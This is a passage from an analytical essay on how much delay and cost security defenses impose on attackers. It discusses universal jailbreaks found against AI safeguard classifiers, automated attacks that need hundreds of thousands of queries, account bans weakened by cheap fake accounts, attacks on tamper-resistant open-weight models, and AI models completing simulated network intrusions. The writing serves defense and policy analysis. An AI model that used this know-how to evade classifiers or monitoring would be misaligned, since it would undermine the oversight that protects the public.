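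It adds that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled people, who would have smaller budgets and would struggle to build such an attack, so the classifiers may still be doing what Anthropic wanted. They did not withstand a skilled team with unlimited queries. Both companies have since developed countermeasures to this attack. The institute doesn't report a separate result for the second version of Anthropic's system.

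### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of tests in which the institute's own experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. An expert needed ten minutes to find one that worked on requests about biological misuse for one model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another model released six months later.

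For the first model, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, which a casual adversary might also have done. For the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which the UK AI Security Institute expects would take a novice far longer. At $200 an hour, the expert's time would cost about $33 for the first model and $1,400 for the second. The higher price would probably deter someone who was merely curious, but it would hardly matter to a group seriously trying to build a biological weapon if it could find someone with the right skills.

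The 40-fold increase comes from only two models, though the UK government made it sound more general by announcing it as a change "between model generations". The experts measured whether the model complied with their requests, not whether its answers were accurate or a novice could have used them.

Progress outside biology has been slower. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the head of the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some companies use their strongest classifiers only for particular subjects, so those classifiers don't screen requests about anything else. Models that anyone can download have even weaker defenses, because users can switch off the classifiers and cheaply undo the model's training to refuse.

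More capable models aren't necessarily harder to attack. In data from a public attack contest, the institute found that capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

### Testing in 2026

The figures published in 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks, so they don't extend the comparison for biology. In April, OpenAI reported that the institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version was any better.

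The next model went through several rounds of attack and repair. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The testers had advantages that a real attacker wouldn't. They could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each input. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

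GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the same family, is one of the two models on which FAR.AI's fixed combinations produced no universal jailbreak. The institute's experts, who could adapt to the safeguards, kept bypassing them. A determined attacker without their privileged access would probably need more time.

OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover them, which is the aim of a deterrent defense. To find weaknesses before attackers did, OpenAI ran automated searches that took more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor. The best jailbreak from these searches at first succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it succeeded on none, though that result doesn't cover other jailbreaks.

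OpenAI also switched off the blocking to measure how much the jailbreak impaired the model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. An attacker who got past the safeguards this way would lose almost none of the model's performance, so companies can't rely on the large losses that Anthropic measured for some jailbreaks.

Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside organisations had tested its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for thousands of hours before their release in June, and that none had found a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). A month earlier, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity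 jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the next version.

If Anthropic's account is right, universal jailbreaks are probably harder to find for these models than for earlier ones, but some may still exist. The prototype of Constitutional Classifiers also withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts, and when Anthropic opened its demonstration to the public a few months later, someone found a universal jailbreak within a week.

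## When does delay help the defender?

If a safeguard takes an expert seven hours to break instead of ten minutes, the defender gains almost seven hours. Those hours protect him only if he notices the attack and can do something about it before they run out. The security writer Winn Schwartau made this into a rule in *Time-based security explained* (1998). A system is secure if

*P* > *D* + *R*,

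where *P* is how long the protection holds, *D* is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and *R* is how long he takes to respond.

In Schwartau's example of a jewellery store, a hammer breaks the window at once, so *P* is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within about a second, and the robbers assume that the police will need two minutes to arrive. The store is exposed for 121 seconds, so the owner has to ask how much a gang could take in that time. Glass that held for three minutes would satisfy the rule.

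For computer networks, Schwartau recommends assuming that *P* is zero, because nobody can measure how long their protection will hold. His example network detects an intruder in ten seconds. Alerting someone takes two minutes, that person needs five more to reach a computer, and the repair takes another two. The intruder therefore has 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and a faster detector could cut that by at most ten seconds.

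Delay helps the defender only after the intruder has been detected. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on protecting buildings, advises that the total delay should equal the guards' response time, measured from the moment a sensor first detects the intruder. Suppose a thief needs three minutes to get through a fence, five to break down a door and fifteen to open a safe, and the guards take 18 minutes to arrive. A sensor on the safe gives the guards only 15 minutes, so they arrive too late, but a sensor on the fence gives them 23. A step that delays an attacker is therefore worth more if it also leaves a trace.

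Detection is no use without a response, either. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014 and told ground control about it. He landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force didn't fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

Farhang and Grossklags also looked for real values of *P* and *D* in a public database of data breaches up to 2016. Of 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malicious software, only 150 had an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average, though victims discovered about a third of the breaches within 60 days. Only five incidents had an exact time between break-in and theft, ranging from two days to two months. In the four where the two times can be compared, the thieves took the data before the victim noticed the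 break-in. Four cases is a very small sample, and a database of breaches leaves out most of the attacks that defenders stopped in time. Still, delaying an attacker by an extra week won't help a victim who takes six months to notice the break-in.

All three times vary from one attack to the next, so comparing averages can be misleading. Suppose an attack takes 20 hours on average, and detection and response together take 10. Suppose also that each side's chance of finishing in the next hour stays the same however long it has already been trying. The attacker then finishes first a third of the time, even though the defender is twice as fast on average.

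### Watching for patterns across queries

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that needed about 660,000 queries. At ten queries a second, that would take just over 18 hours. A classifier that judges each exchange separately gains nothing from this delay, because it doesn't connect a blocked input to the ones that follow. Monitoring across queries, which the institute recommends, gives Anthropic a chance to notice the attack while it is still running.

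The repetition formula works in the defender's favour here. If each query has one chance in 100,000 of alerting the company, the company has a 99.9 percent chance of noticing the attack before it is complete. The attacker could slow down to look less suspicious, but at one query a minute he would need 15 months, and the company would probably have changed its classifiers by then.

Anthropic has described such patterns in a different kind of misuse, *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated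 accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also found shared payment methods and identical patterns of use. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations.

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but it also attributes more than 13 million exchanges to the campaign, so the detection came too late to prevent large-scale copying. Late detection can still limit the damage from distillation, because the copier gains a little from each answer and cutting him off stops him from collecting the rest. Someone searching for a jailbreak may gain nothing until he finds one. But if the company bans him halfway through, what he has learned is still saved on his own computer, and he can continue from another account.

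### What bans do to the price of an attack

A company that bans accounts too readily will also lose honest customers. The second version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. If every harmless request were equally likely to be refused, a customer who sent 1,000 of them would have a 39 percent chance of at least one refusal, so a company couldn't reasonably ban people after one. The chance of five or more would be about one in 5,800. An attacker who was refused half the time would reach five refusals after about ten requests.

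The mistakes probably mostly affect people such as biologists, whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones. The company would then need a more lenient limit or someone to review each case.

The published attack cost about $330 with no bans. Suppose instead that the company bans an account after every 1,000 queries and that a new account costs $10. Both figures are invented. The attacker needs 660 accounts, which cost $6,600, so the attack now costs $6,930, or 21 times as much. In general, the total is

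$330 + 660,000 × (price of an account) / (queries before a ban).

The table shows the total for other values.

| Queries before a ban | Accounts needed | Total at $0.26 per account | Total at $10 per account | Total at $100 per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,000 | $17,490 | $660,330 | $6,600,330 |
| 100 | 6,600 | $2,046 | $66,330 | $660,330 |
| 1,000 | 660 | $502 | $6,930 | $66,330 |
| 10,000 | 66 | $347 | $990 | $6,930 |

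The 26 cents is a real price, though not for an AI service. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes a market where sellers get fake accounts past the text-message check that many websites require. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. But when the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked only 21 percent of the time, so a buyer would need about five attempts per account. Even so, at prices like these, a ban after every 1,000 queries adds little to the cost of an attack. At 26 cents an account, the attack costs only one and a half times the original $330.

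Bans also take up the attacker's time. If he needs ten minutes to set up each of 660 accounts by hand, he spends 110 hours, during which the company could notice him. A program could do the work much faster, unless each account needs something a program can't easily supply.

Another $6,600 for accounts would hardly have deterred people who were willing to spend months developing the attack. The increase would matter much more to someone who obtained the finished method, because their bill would rise from $330 to $6,930.

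Stolen accounts can eliminate the extra cost. Suppose an attacker buys 660 stolen logins for 50 cents each and the owners' subscriptions cover the queries. He pays $330, the same as he would without bans, and the company has banned 660 of its own customers. The company may have to restore their accounts, so it would do better to stop the attacker at the login page.

Accounts shared among many users cause a different problem. Anthropic describes services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account it bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Spread over 20,000 accounts, the 660,000 queries come to 33 each, so a limit of 1,000 per account would never take effect. A limit of ten would still work, because it would exhaust the whole network after 200,000 queries. If the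 limit is too high to take effect, the company has to recognise that the accounts belong together.

### Identity checks

A company can make accounts scarcer by verifying users' identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company is introducing identity and business checks "for a few use cases". TechRadar reports that users need a government document, such as a passport or driving licence, to use certain capabilities, and that some users worry about what happens to their data.

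Identity checks place much more of the burden on the attacker than the proof-of-work schemes for e-mail did. An honest customer shows a passport once, while an attacker who loses 660 accounts needs 660 identities. But a check that takes an honest person only a few minutes can exclude someone who has no passport or doesn't want to send a copy to a company.

Attackers can also buy accounts that have already passed a check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop for TikTok accounts with a category that implies the accounts have passed China's national identity check. An identity check may therefore only raise the price the attacker pays for each account. That could still be worthwhile, since at $100 an account and one ban per 1,000 queries, the attack in the table costs $66,330.

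Bans and identity checks help less once someone has found a universal jailbreak. That person and anyone they share it with can use it in a handful of queries, which may be too few to reveal a pattern. The company then has to fix the flaw.

### Can repairs catch up with attacks?

Majumdar and Chavan ask when continued testing and repair will eventually protect an AI system. They assume that each round of testing has at least a fixed chance ε of discovering any particular attack that still works. They also assume that the defender repairs every attack he discovers before the next round, and that no later change undoes a repair. Any one attack then has at most a (1 − ε)^*t* chance of still working after *t* rounds. If there are *N* attacks, the chance that at least one still works is at most

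*N*(1 − ε)^*t*.

This falls towards zero as testing continues, so the defender eventually closes every attack in a finite set. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1 percent, he can be 99 percent sure after 1,152 rounds that he has closed them all. With a million attacks, he needs 1,843 rounds.

A thousand times as many attacks take only 60 percent longer because ε applies to each attack separately. With a million attacks open, the testers would have to find about 10,000 in the first round. Majumdar and Chavan also work out a slower case, in which each round tests one attack chosen at random. The average number of rounds is then *N*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*), or about 7,500 for 1,000 attacks and 14.4 million for a million.

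Broader repairs can make up for slow testing. If the 1,000 attacks belong to ten families of 100, and repairing one attack blocks the whole family, the average number of rounds falls from about 7,500 to 29. Finding out why an attack worked may therefore help a defender more than blocking hundreds of examples.

New attacks also become possible when a company gives its model longer conversations or new tools. Suppose two new attacks become possible every day and the defender closes one a day, oldest first. He closes every attack eventually, but after a year 365 are open, and the number is still rising. Majumdar and Chavan prove more generally that a defender can eventually close each attack and still have at least one open at every moment. If new attacks appear more slowly than the defender can find and close them, he may have periods with none open. An attacker needs only one attack that works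 today, so closing it eventually doesn't stop him.

### When discovery and repair deter an attacker

Majumdar and Chavan then treat a single flaw as a race. The attacker pays in advance for an amount of search effort *a*, at a cost *c* per unit, and each unit adds *r* to the rate at which he finds the flaw. The defender finds it at rate *m*. If the attacker gets there first, he earns *v* for each day that the flaw still works, and the defender repairs it at rate μ. The attacker's expected profit is

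(*v*/μ) · *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.

The fraction *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) is his chance of finding the flaw first, and 1/μ is the average number of days before the repair. The first small amount of effort earns him *vr*/(*m*μ) per unit and costs him *c*, and each further unit earns less. He therefore stays away if

*m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*.

To deter the attacker, the defender's average discovery time multiplied by average repair time must be no more than *c*/(*vr*). Suppose a flaw earns the attacker $400 a day and every $100 of effort adds about 1 percentage point to his daily chance of finding it. Then *c*/(*vr*) is 25. The defender can deter him by finding flaws in five days and repairing them in five, or by finding them in ten and repairing them in two and a half.

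If discovery and repair each take ten days, the attacker spends $1,000 and has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw first. Halving either time reduces his chance to 29 percent. Faster repair helps more here, because it also halves the time he has to use the flaw. If his failures count as zero days, he can use it for an average of 1.5 days with faster repair and 2.9 days with faster discovery. Majumdar and Chavan's own numbers are also only illustrative, so the model doesn't show how fast a real company would need to be.

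The model fits an attacker who earns money each day, such as someone selling access to a jailbroken chatbot. It doesn't fit someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon, because he may gain as much from a flaw that works for an hour as from one that works for a year. If his gain is a single sum *V*, the condition becomes *m* ≥ *Vr*/*c*, which doesn't depend on how quickly the defender makes repairs after a break-in. The defender can deter this attacker only by finding flaws before he does.

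### When repairs fail or wear off

Repairs that sometimes fail would mainly slow the defender down. If half of them failed at random without damaging earlier ones, the defender would need about twice as many rounds to reach the same confidence. Repairs that are too narrow are a worse problem. The UK AI Security Institute expected more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had fixed in GPT-5.6. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues write in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that the institute's automated attack is not "a one-off vulnerability that can be patched". A company can block an input that the attack produces, but the attack may then produce another.

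Repairs that wear off undermine the result more seriously. Suppose again that there are 1,000 attacks and each round of testing has a 1 percent chance of finding each open one. Now suppose each repaired attack has a 0.1 percent chance per round of working again, perhaps because new training has weakened the model's refusals. The open share settles at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9 percent, so the defender is left with around 91 open attacks at any time, however long he continues testing.

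Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that further training can disrupt a model's safety training. They propose keeping a growing record of past attacks and harmless requests, and rejecting any update that lets through a recorded attack or blocks a recorded harmless request. This would catch an update that makes a recorded attack work again, but it wouldn't show that the update also stops reworded versions. If the system's responses vary randomly, blocking an attack in one retest is also weak evidence that the update reliably blocks it.

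The assumption about discovery can also fail. An attacker may find a flaw that the company's testers would never think to look for, then use it too rarely to attract attention. For that flaw, ε is close to zero, so the bound on the number of rounds is almost useless.

### Artwork that cannot be protected again

Some defenders, such as an artist who posts a picture online, can neither see attempts to defeat their defense nor change it after release. Anyone can copy the picture and use it to train an image generator to imitate the artist's style. Glaze, a free program, makes small changes to the picture, called a *cloak*, that are meant to mislead the generator about that style. Someone who wants to remove the cloak can practise on their own computer for as long as they like. The artist can't detect this, so even a cloak that takes years to defeat doesn't satisfy Schwartau's rule.

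*Glaze* (2023), the paper by the program's developers, tested several ways of defeating the cloak, including adding noise to the pictures, compressing them and trying to clean them up afterwards. None restored successful imitation, mostly because the imitations were of poor quality. The tests covered only what the developers tried in 2023, but a picture posted that year also has to withstand any method invented later.

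New removal methods soon appeared. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team responded to two of them with version 2.1, which it said was more resistant, and pointed out that both methods reduced picture quality. *GLEAN* presents another removal tool, trained on version 2.1, and calls the results promising. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a program that detects the changes made by Glaze and a related tool, Nightshade, estimates them, and subtracts them from the picture. Removing a cloak may not be enough to imitate the artist well, since the cleaned picture may have lost some of the detail that an imitator needs.

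An update to Glaze helps with pictures that an artist hasn't posted yet. The artist can also replace the old ones on their own website, but not the copies that other people have already saved. A tool that removes an older version's cloak may therefore work on every saved picture that has it.

Nightshade's developers, who also made Glaze, answer part of this objection. Nightshade alters pictures so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong thing, such as what a particular object looks like. *Nightshade* (2023) presents the tool as a "powerful disincentive" against collecting pictures without permission. The developers want to raise the cost of ignoring artists' wishes, and any filter would have to process millions or billions of pictures. If a company detects the altered pictures and leaves them out of its training data, the artists have got what they wanted.

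That argument is reasonable for a company that collects pictures in bulk, but weaker for someone who wants to imitate one artist. Suppose checking and cleaning a picture costs a tenth of a cent. A company with a billion pictures would pay $1 million, and might prefer to leave out the altered ones or buy a licence, while an imitator with 200 pictures by one painter would pay 20 cents. Cheap removal also weakens the argument about detection, because a company that can clean altered pictures has less reason to leave them out.

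### Models that anyone can download

Developers of *open-weight* models face the same problem. They publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download them, run the model privately and change it. The developer can't monitor the attempts, ban the user or repair a copy on someone else's computer.

*Tamper-resistant* training is meant to make it harder for users to retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests. One method simulates retraining attacks during the original training and adjusts the weights so that the refusals survive. Another makes the model lose general ability when someone retrains it for harm. If either worked well, it could be a strong deterrent, since the attacker would need much more computation or be left with a much less useful model.

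In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that two well-known attacks, needing little computation and no retraining, raised success rates against these two methods from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. The models already contained much of the harmful knowledge from their original training, so an attacker didn't need to teach it to them. The defenses were meant to withstand computationally intensive retraining but left an easier route open, as Securam's safe locks did. The tests used small models, with at most eight billion weights. Kuo and colleagues also propose an additional defense, which reduced the attacks' success by only 10 to 20 percent.

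It is hard to say how much work any of these methods adds for an attacker. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field, because researchers test their defenses with different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. This makes the defenses easier to compare, but an attacker with the weights can use a method that isn't among the nine. The developer can apply what they learn from such an attack to their next model, but the copies people have already downloaded stay as they are.

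## How long does the added cost last?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent months developing its attack on Anthropic's classifiers, after which each repeat cost about $330. A defense can make an attack harder to develop or more expensive to repeat. An attack only has to be developed once, because whoever develops it can share the method, but everyone who uses it has to pay each time.

Suppose a break takes $100,000 to develop and 10,000 people use it. The development cost comes to $10 each. If development costs *F*, each use costs *c*, and *n* people use the break once, the average cost per person is

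*F*/*n* + *c*.

The table compares two ways of strengthening a defense that costs $100,000 to break the first time and nothing after that. One makes the break ten times more expensive to develop, and the other adds a $20 step each time an attacker uses it.

| People using the break | Original defense | Ten times the development cost | $20 more per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,020 |
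| 100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,020 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $100 | $30 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.10 | $1 | $20.10 |

The $20 step is almost worthless against a lone attacker, but once more than 45,000 people share the break, it adds more to each person's cost than their share of the extra $900,000 in development.

The users of a break don't have to share the cost of developing it, either. A determined attacker who expects to gain $1 million from his own target can pay the whole $100,000, make his profit, and then give the method away. Thousands of casual attackers who would never have spent $100,000, or even an evening, developing a break can then use his for only *c* each.

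### What limits sharing

EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, is a well-known case of an attack tool spreading. The US National Security Agency reportedly developed it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. In June, NotPetya, a program that destroyed data, spread partly by the same method. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from an American think tank, counts both among the most damaging cyberattacks of the past decade. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so neither attacker was a casual adversary, but both got the tool without having to pay to develop it.

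Microsoft had released a patch in March, a month before the tool became public, but the attacks still spread through computers whose owners hadn't installed it. A patch limits how many attackers share a break only if it reaches the targets before many attackers start using the break. Suppose a break costs $100,000 and 100 new people start using it each day. If a patch takes full effect after ten days, 1,000 people will have shared the cost, at $100 each. If it takes a hundred days, 10,000 people will have shared it, at $10 each. A company that runs its own chatbot can repair it for everyone at once, while a software maker has to wait for its customers to install the patch.

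Attackers also seem to be getting faster. IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These averages cover only flaws that someone exploited. If they are grouped by year of disclosure, the latest average is also biased downwards, because the data could include a flaw disclosed in spring 2026 only if someone exploited it within weeks.

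Another limit is the secrecy attackers impose on themselves. The more people use a break, the sooner the defender is likely to notice and fix it, so an attacker with a valuable target has good reason to keep it secret. According to IAPS, governments have long found or bought unknown flaws to use against well-defended targets. IAPS expects each flaw to lose strategic value if AI lets more groups find the same flaws independently. An attacker who thinks a rival will soon expose his method may use it widely while he can.

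Some ways of breaking a defense work against only one target. The name of a bank customer's dog can open that customer's account, but publishing it doesn't help anyone rob somebody else. It can still help a second attacker against the same customer. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made in breaking into a system. A defender who cleans up only partly after a break-in may therefore make the next attack quicker and cheaper than the first.

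### What happens when tedious work becomes cheap?

Many extra steps deter attackers because they are tedious. A skilled attacker could complete them, but he would need weeks of careful work and might rather do something else. AI systems that can do the work overnight weaken this kind of defense even when the number of steps stays the same.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected organisations because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, which describes Anthropic's own tests, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) advise defenders to reconsider measures that make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible". Measures whose value comes mainly from "friction rather than hard barriers", they write, "may become considerably weaker" against attackers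 who use such models.

The post gives two examples of hard barriers: a rule that no part of a computer's memory may be both writable and executable, and the shuffling of memory locations, which Ganesh and colleagues had judged resistant only under some conditions. It also describes Mythos Preview getting round the shuffling by using a second flaw, so a hard barrier can still be passed. "Hard" seems to mean that persistence alone isn't enough, because the attacker needs another flaw and there may not be one.

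The results on Linux fit this reading. Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's layers of defense for this. When Mythos Preview started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases, though the defenses meant it had to combine two, three or sometimes four flaws to do so.

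Carlini and colleagues also published some costs:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 searches of the operating system OpenBSD, which found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems | Under $20,000 |
| Several hundred searches of the video software FFmpeg, which found several important flaws | About $10,000 |
| Turning a known Linux flaw into a working attack, in half a day | Under $1,000 |
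| Turning a second known Linux flaw into a working attack with the help of another, in under a day | Under $2,000 |

The search that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody knew beforehand which of the thousand searches would succeed, so an attacker would have to budget for many of them.

The two Linux attacks used flaws that developers had fixed more than a year earlier. A skilled researcher used to need days to weeks to find a way to exploit a fixed flaw, and that delay gave owners time to install the patch. If an expert at $200 an hour had needed two weeks for the second attack, the work would have cost $16,000, at least eight times what the model cost. The comparison is rough because Carlini and colleagues chose these two attacks as the best examples of what the model could do, and the prices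 leave out the several days people spent checking and explaining the results. Both attacks also depended on a setting that most well-protected machines disable.

Carlini and colleagues add that recompiling Linux with different settings would probably break both attacks. This dependence on settings used to be a good reason to expect an attack to stay limited to one kind of target, but it is a weaker reason if a model can adapt the attack for another few hundred dollars.

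A capable model can work like a shared attack tool. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a computer remotely, went to bed, and had a working attack in the morning. They didn't need the skill themselves because the company had already paid to train a model that had it.

Anthropic was describing its own product, and more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so outsiders couldn't examine them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports one sceptical argument, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and its release didn't cause a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but attackers would have had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards first, and the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that attacks stayed as hard as before.

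### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI independently tested the model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

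In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, two equally good versions would show a gain at least this large by chance about 18 percent of the time. However, the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that no model had completed before.

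A long chain of steps can lose its value quickly if attackers get slightly better at each step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and fails if any step fails. An attacker who succeeds at each step 96.3 percent of the time will finish 30 percent of the time. If the rate per step rises to 98.4 percent, the attacker will finish 60 percent of the time, and the defender would need about 75 steps to bring that back to 30 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry one that fails, so these figures are not estimates of Mythos Preview's reliability.

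Extra steps still add to the attacker's work. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the simulation, tested seven earlier models and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computation they used, so each tenfold increase in computation produced roughly the same improvement. For a given model, then, each further advance along the chain takes more computation than the last, and the defense weakens mainly when a better model arrives.

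The Last Ones was easier to attack than many real networks. The model started the simulation with access to the network, and AISI had built a sequence of weaknesses into it. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

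### How many months does a longer task buy?

AISI also measures the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, where length means the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend continued, a defense that made the attacker's task *k* times longer would keep its effect for about

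4.7 × log₂ *k* months.

For example, making a one-hour task take eight hours would help for three doublings, or 14 months. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it would help for two years. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of both trends, so the benefit may last less than 14 months.

These numbers are only a guide. AISI says its trend is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and just six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. An attacker who can keep trying may also accept a success rate far below 80 percent, which would end the delay sooner.

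An attacker who can't get past a company's safeguards may have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. In July, AISI reported that these models were closer behind the leading ones than in 2025, when they lagged by six to ten months. By December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was citing a lag of four to six months. The safeguards on the leading models could therefore delay the attackers they stop by around five months, on top of the 14 months.

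### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. The counts were 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

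Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, and cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had withstood every attempt before GPT-6 Astra, and the next model generation cut the median cost of a successful run by 61 percent.

The $168 covers finding a break, because AISI gave the models an objective but no instructions for reaching it. This low cost weakens one of the limits on sharing. If 10,000 networks each needed a different break, attacking them all would cost $1 billion at $100,000 per break, but only $1.68 million at $168. At the lower price, attackers would not need to share breaks.

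A real attacker would pay more than that because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any login details. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for or responding to intruders. Some Windows security features were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the results don't show a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). A team that noticed the intrusion within a few hours would have had time to interrupt the median run.

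Many organisations have no such team. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. People already use weaker models in real attacks. IAPS describes a lone attacker who reportedly automated parts of a campaign against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026 and got into hundreds of internal servers in under two months.

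### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can share one-off costs too. If a developer pays $20,000 to find a set of flaws and repairs them, everyone who installs the update benefits, however many people that is. A flaw repaired before release never affects users. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models with *fuzzers*, programs that feed software random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but developers now rely on them to find flaws first. Carlini and colleagues expect AI likewise to favour defenders eventually, after a difficult transition.

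AISI reports that it tried several recent models on its own systems and that all of them found something worth patching. IAPS adds that many organisations have been unable to afford experts to stage a practice attack but could now afford automated tests. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to Mythos Preview's successor and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, whose maintainers often can't pay for this work.

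AI has so far made it easier to find flaws than to get repairs installed. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations running industrial equipment, in which only 15 percent installed patches at least monthly. About half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about half worried about having to stop their equipment. A model can write a patch in minutes, but a hospital or waterworks may still have to wait for a safe time to restart its machines. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and to take systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them.

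### Steps that software can't do

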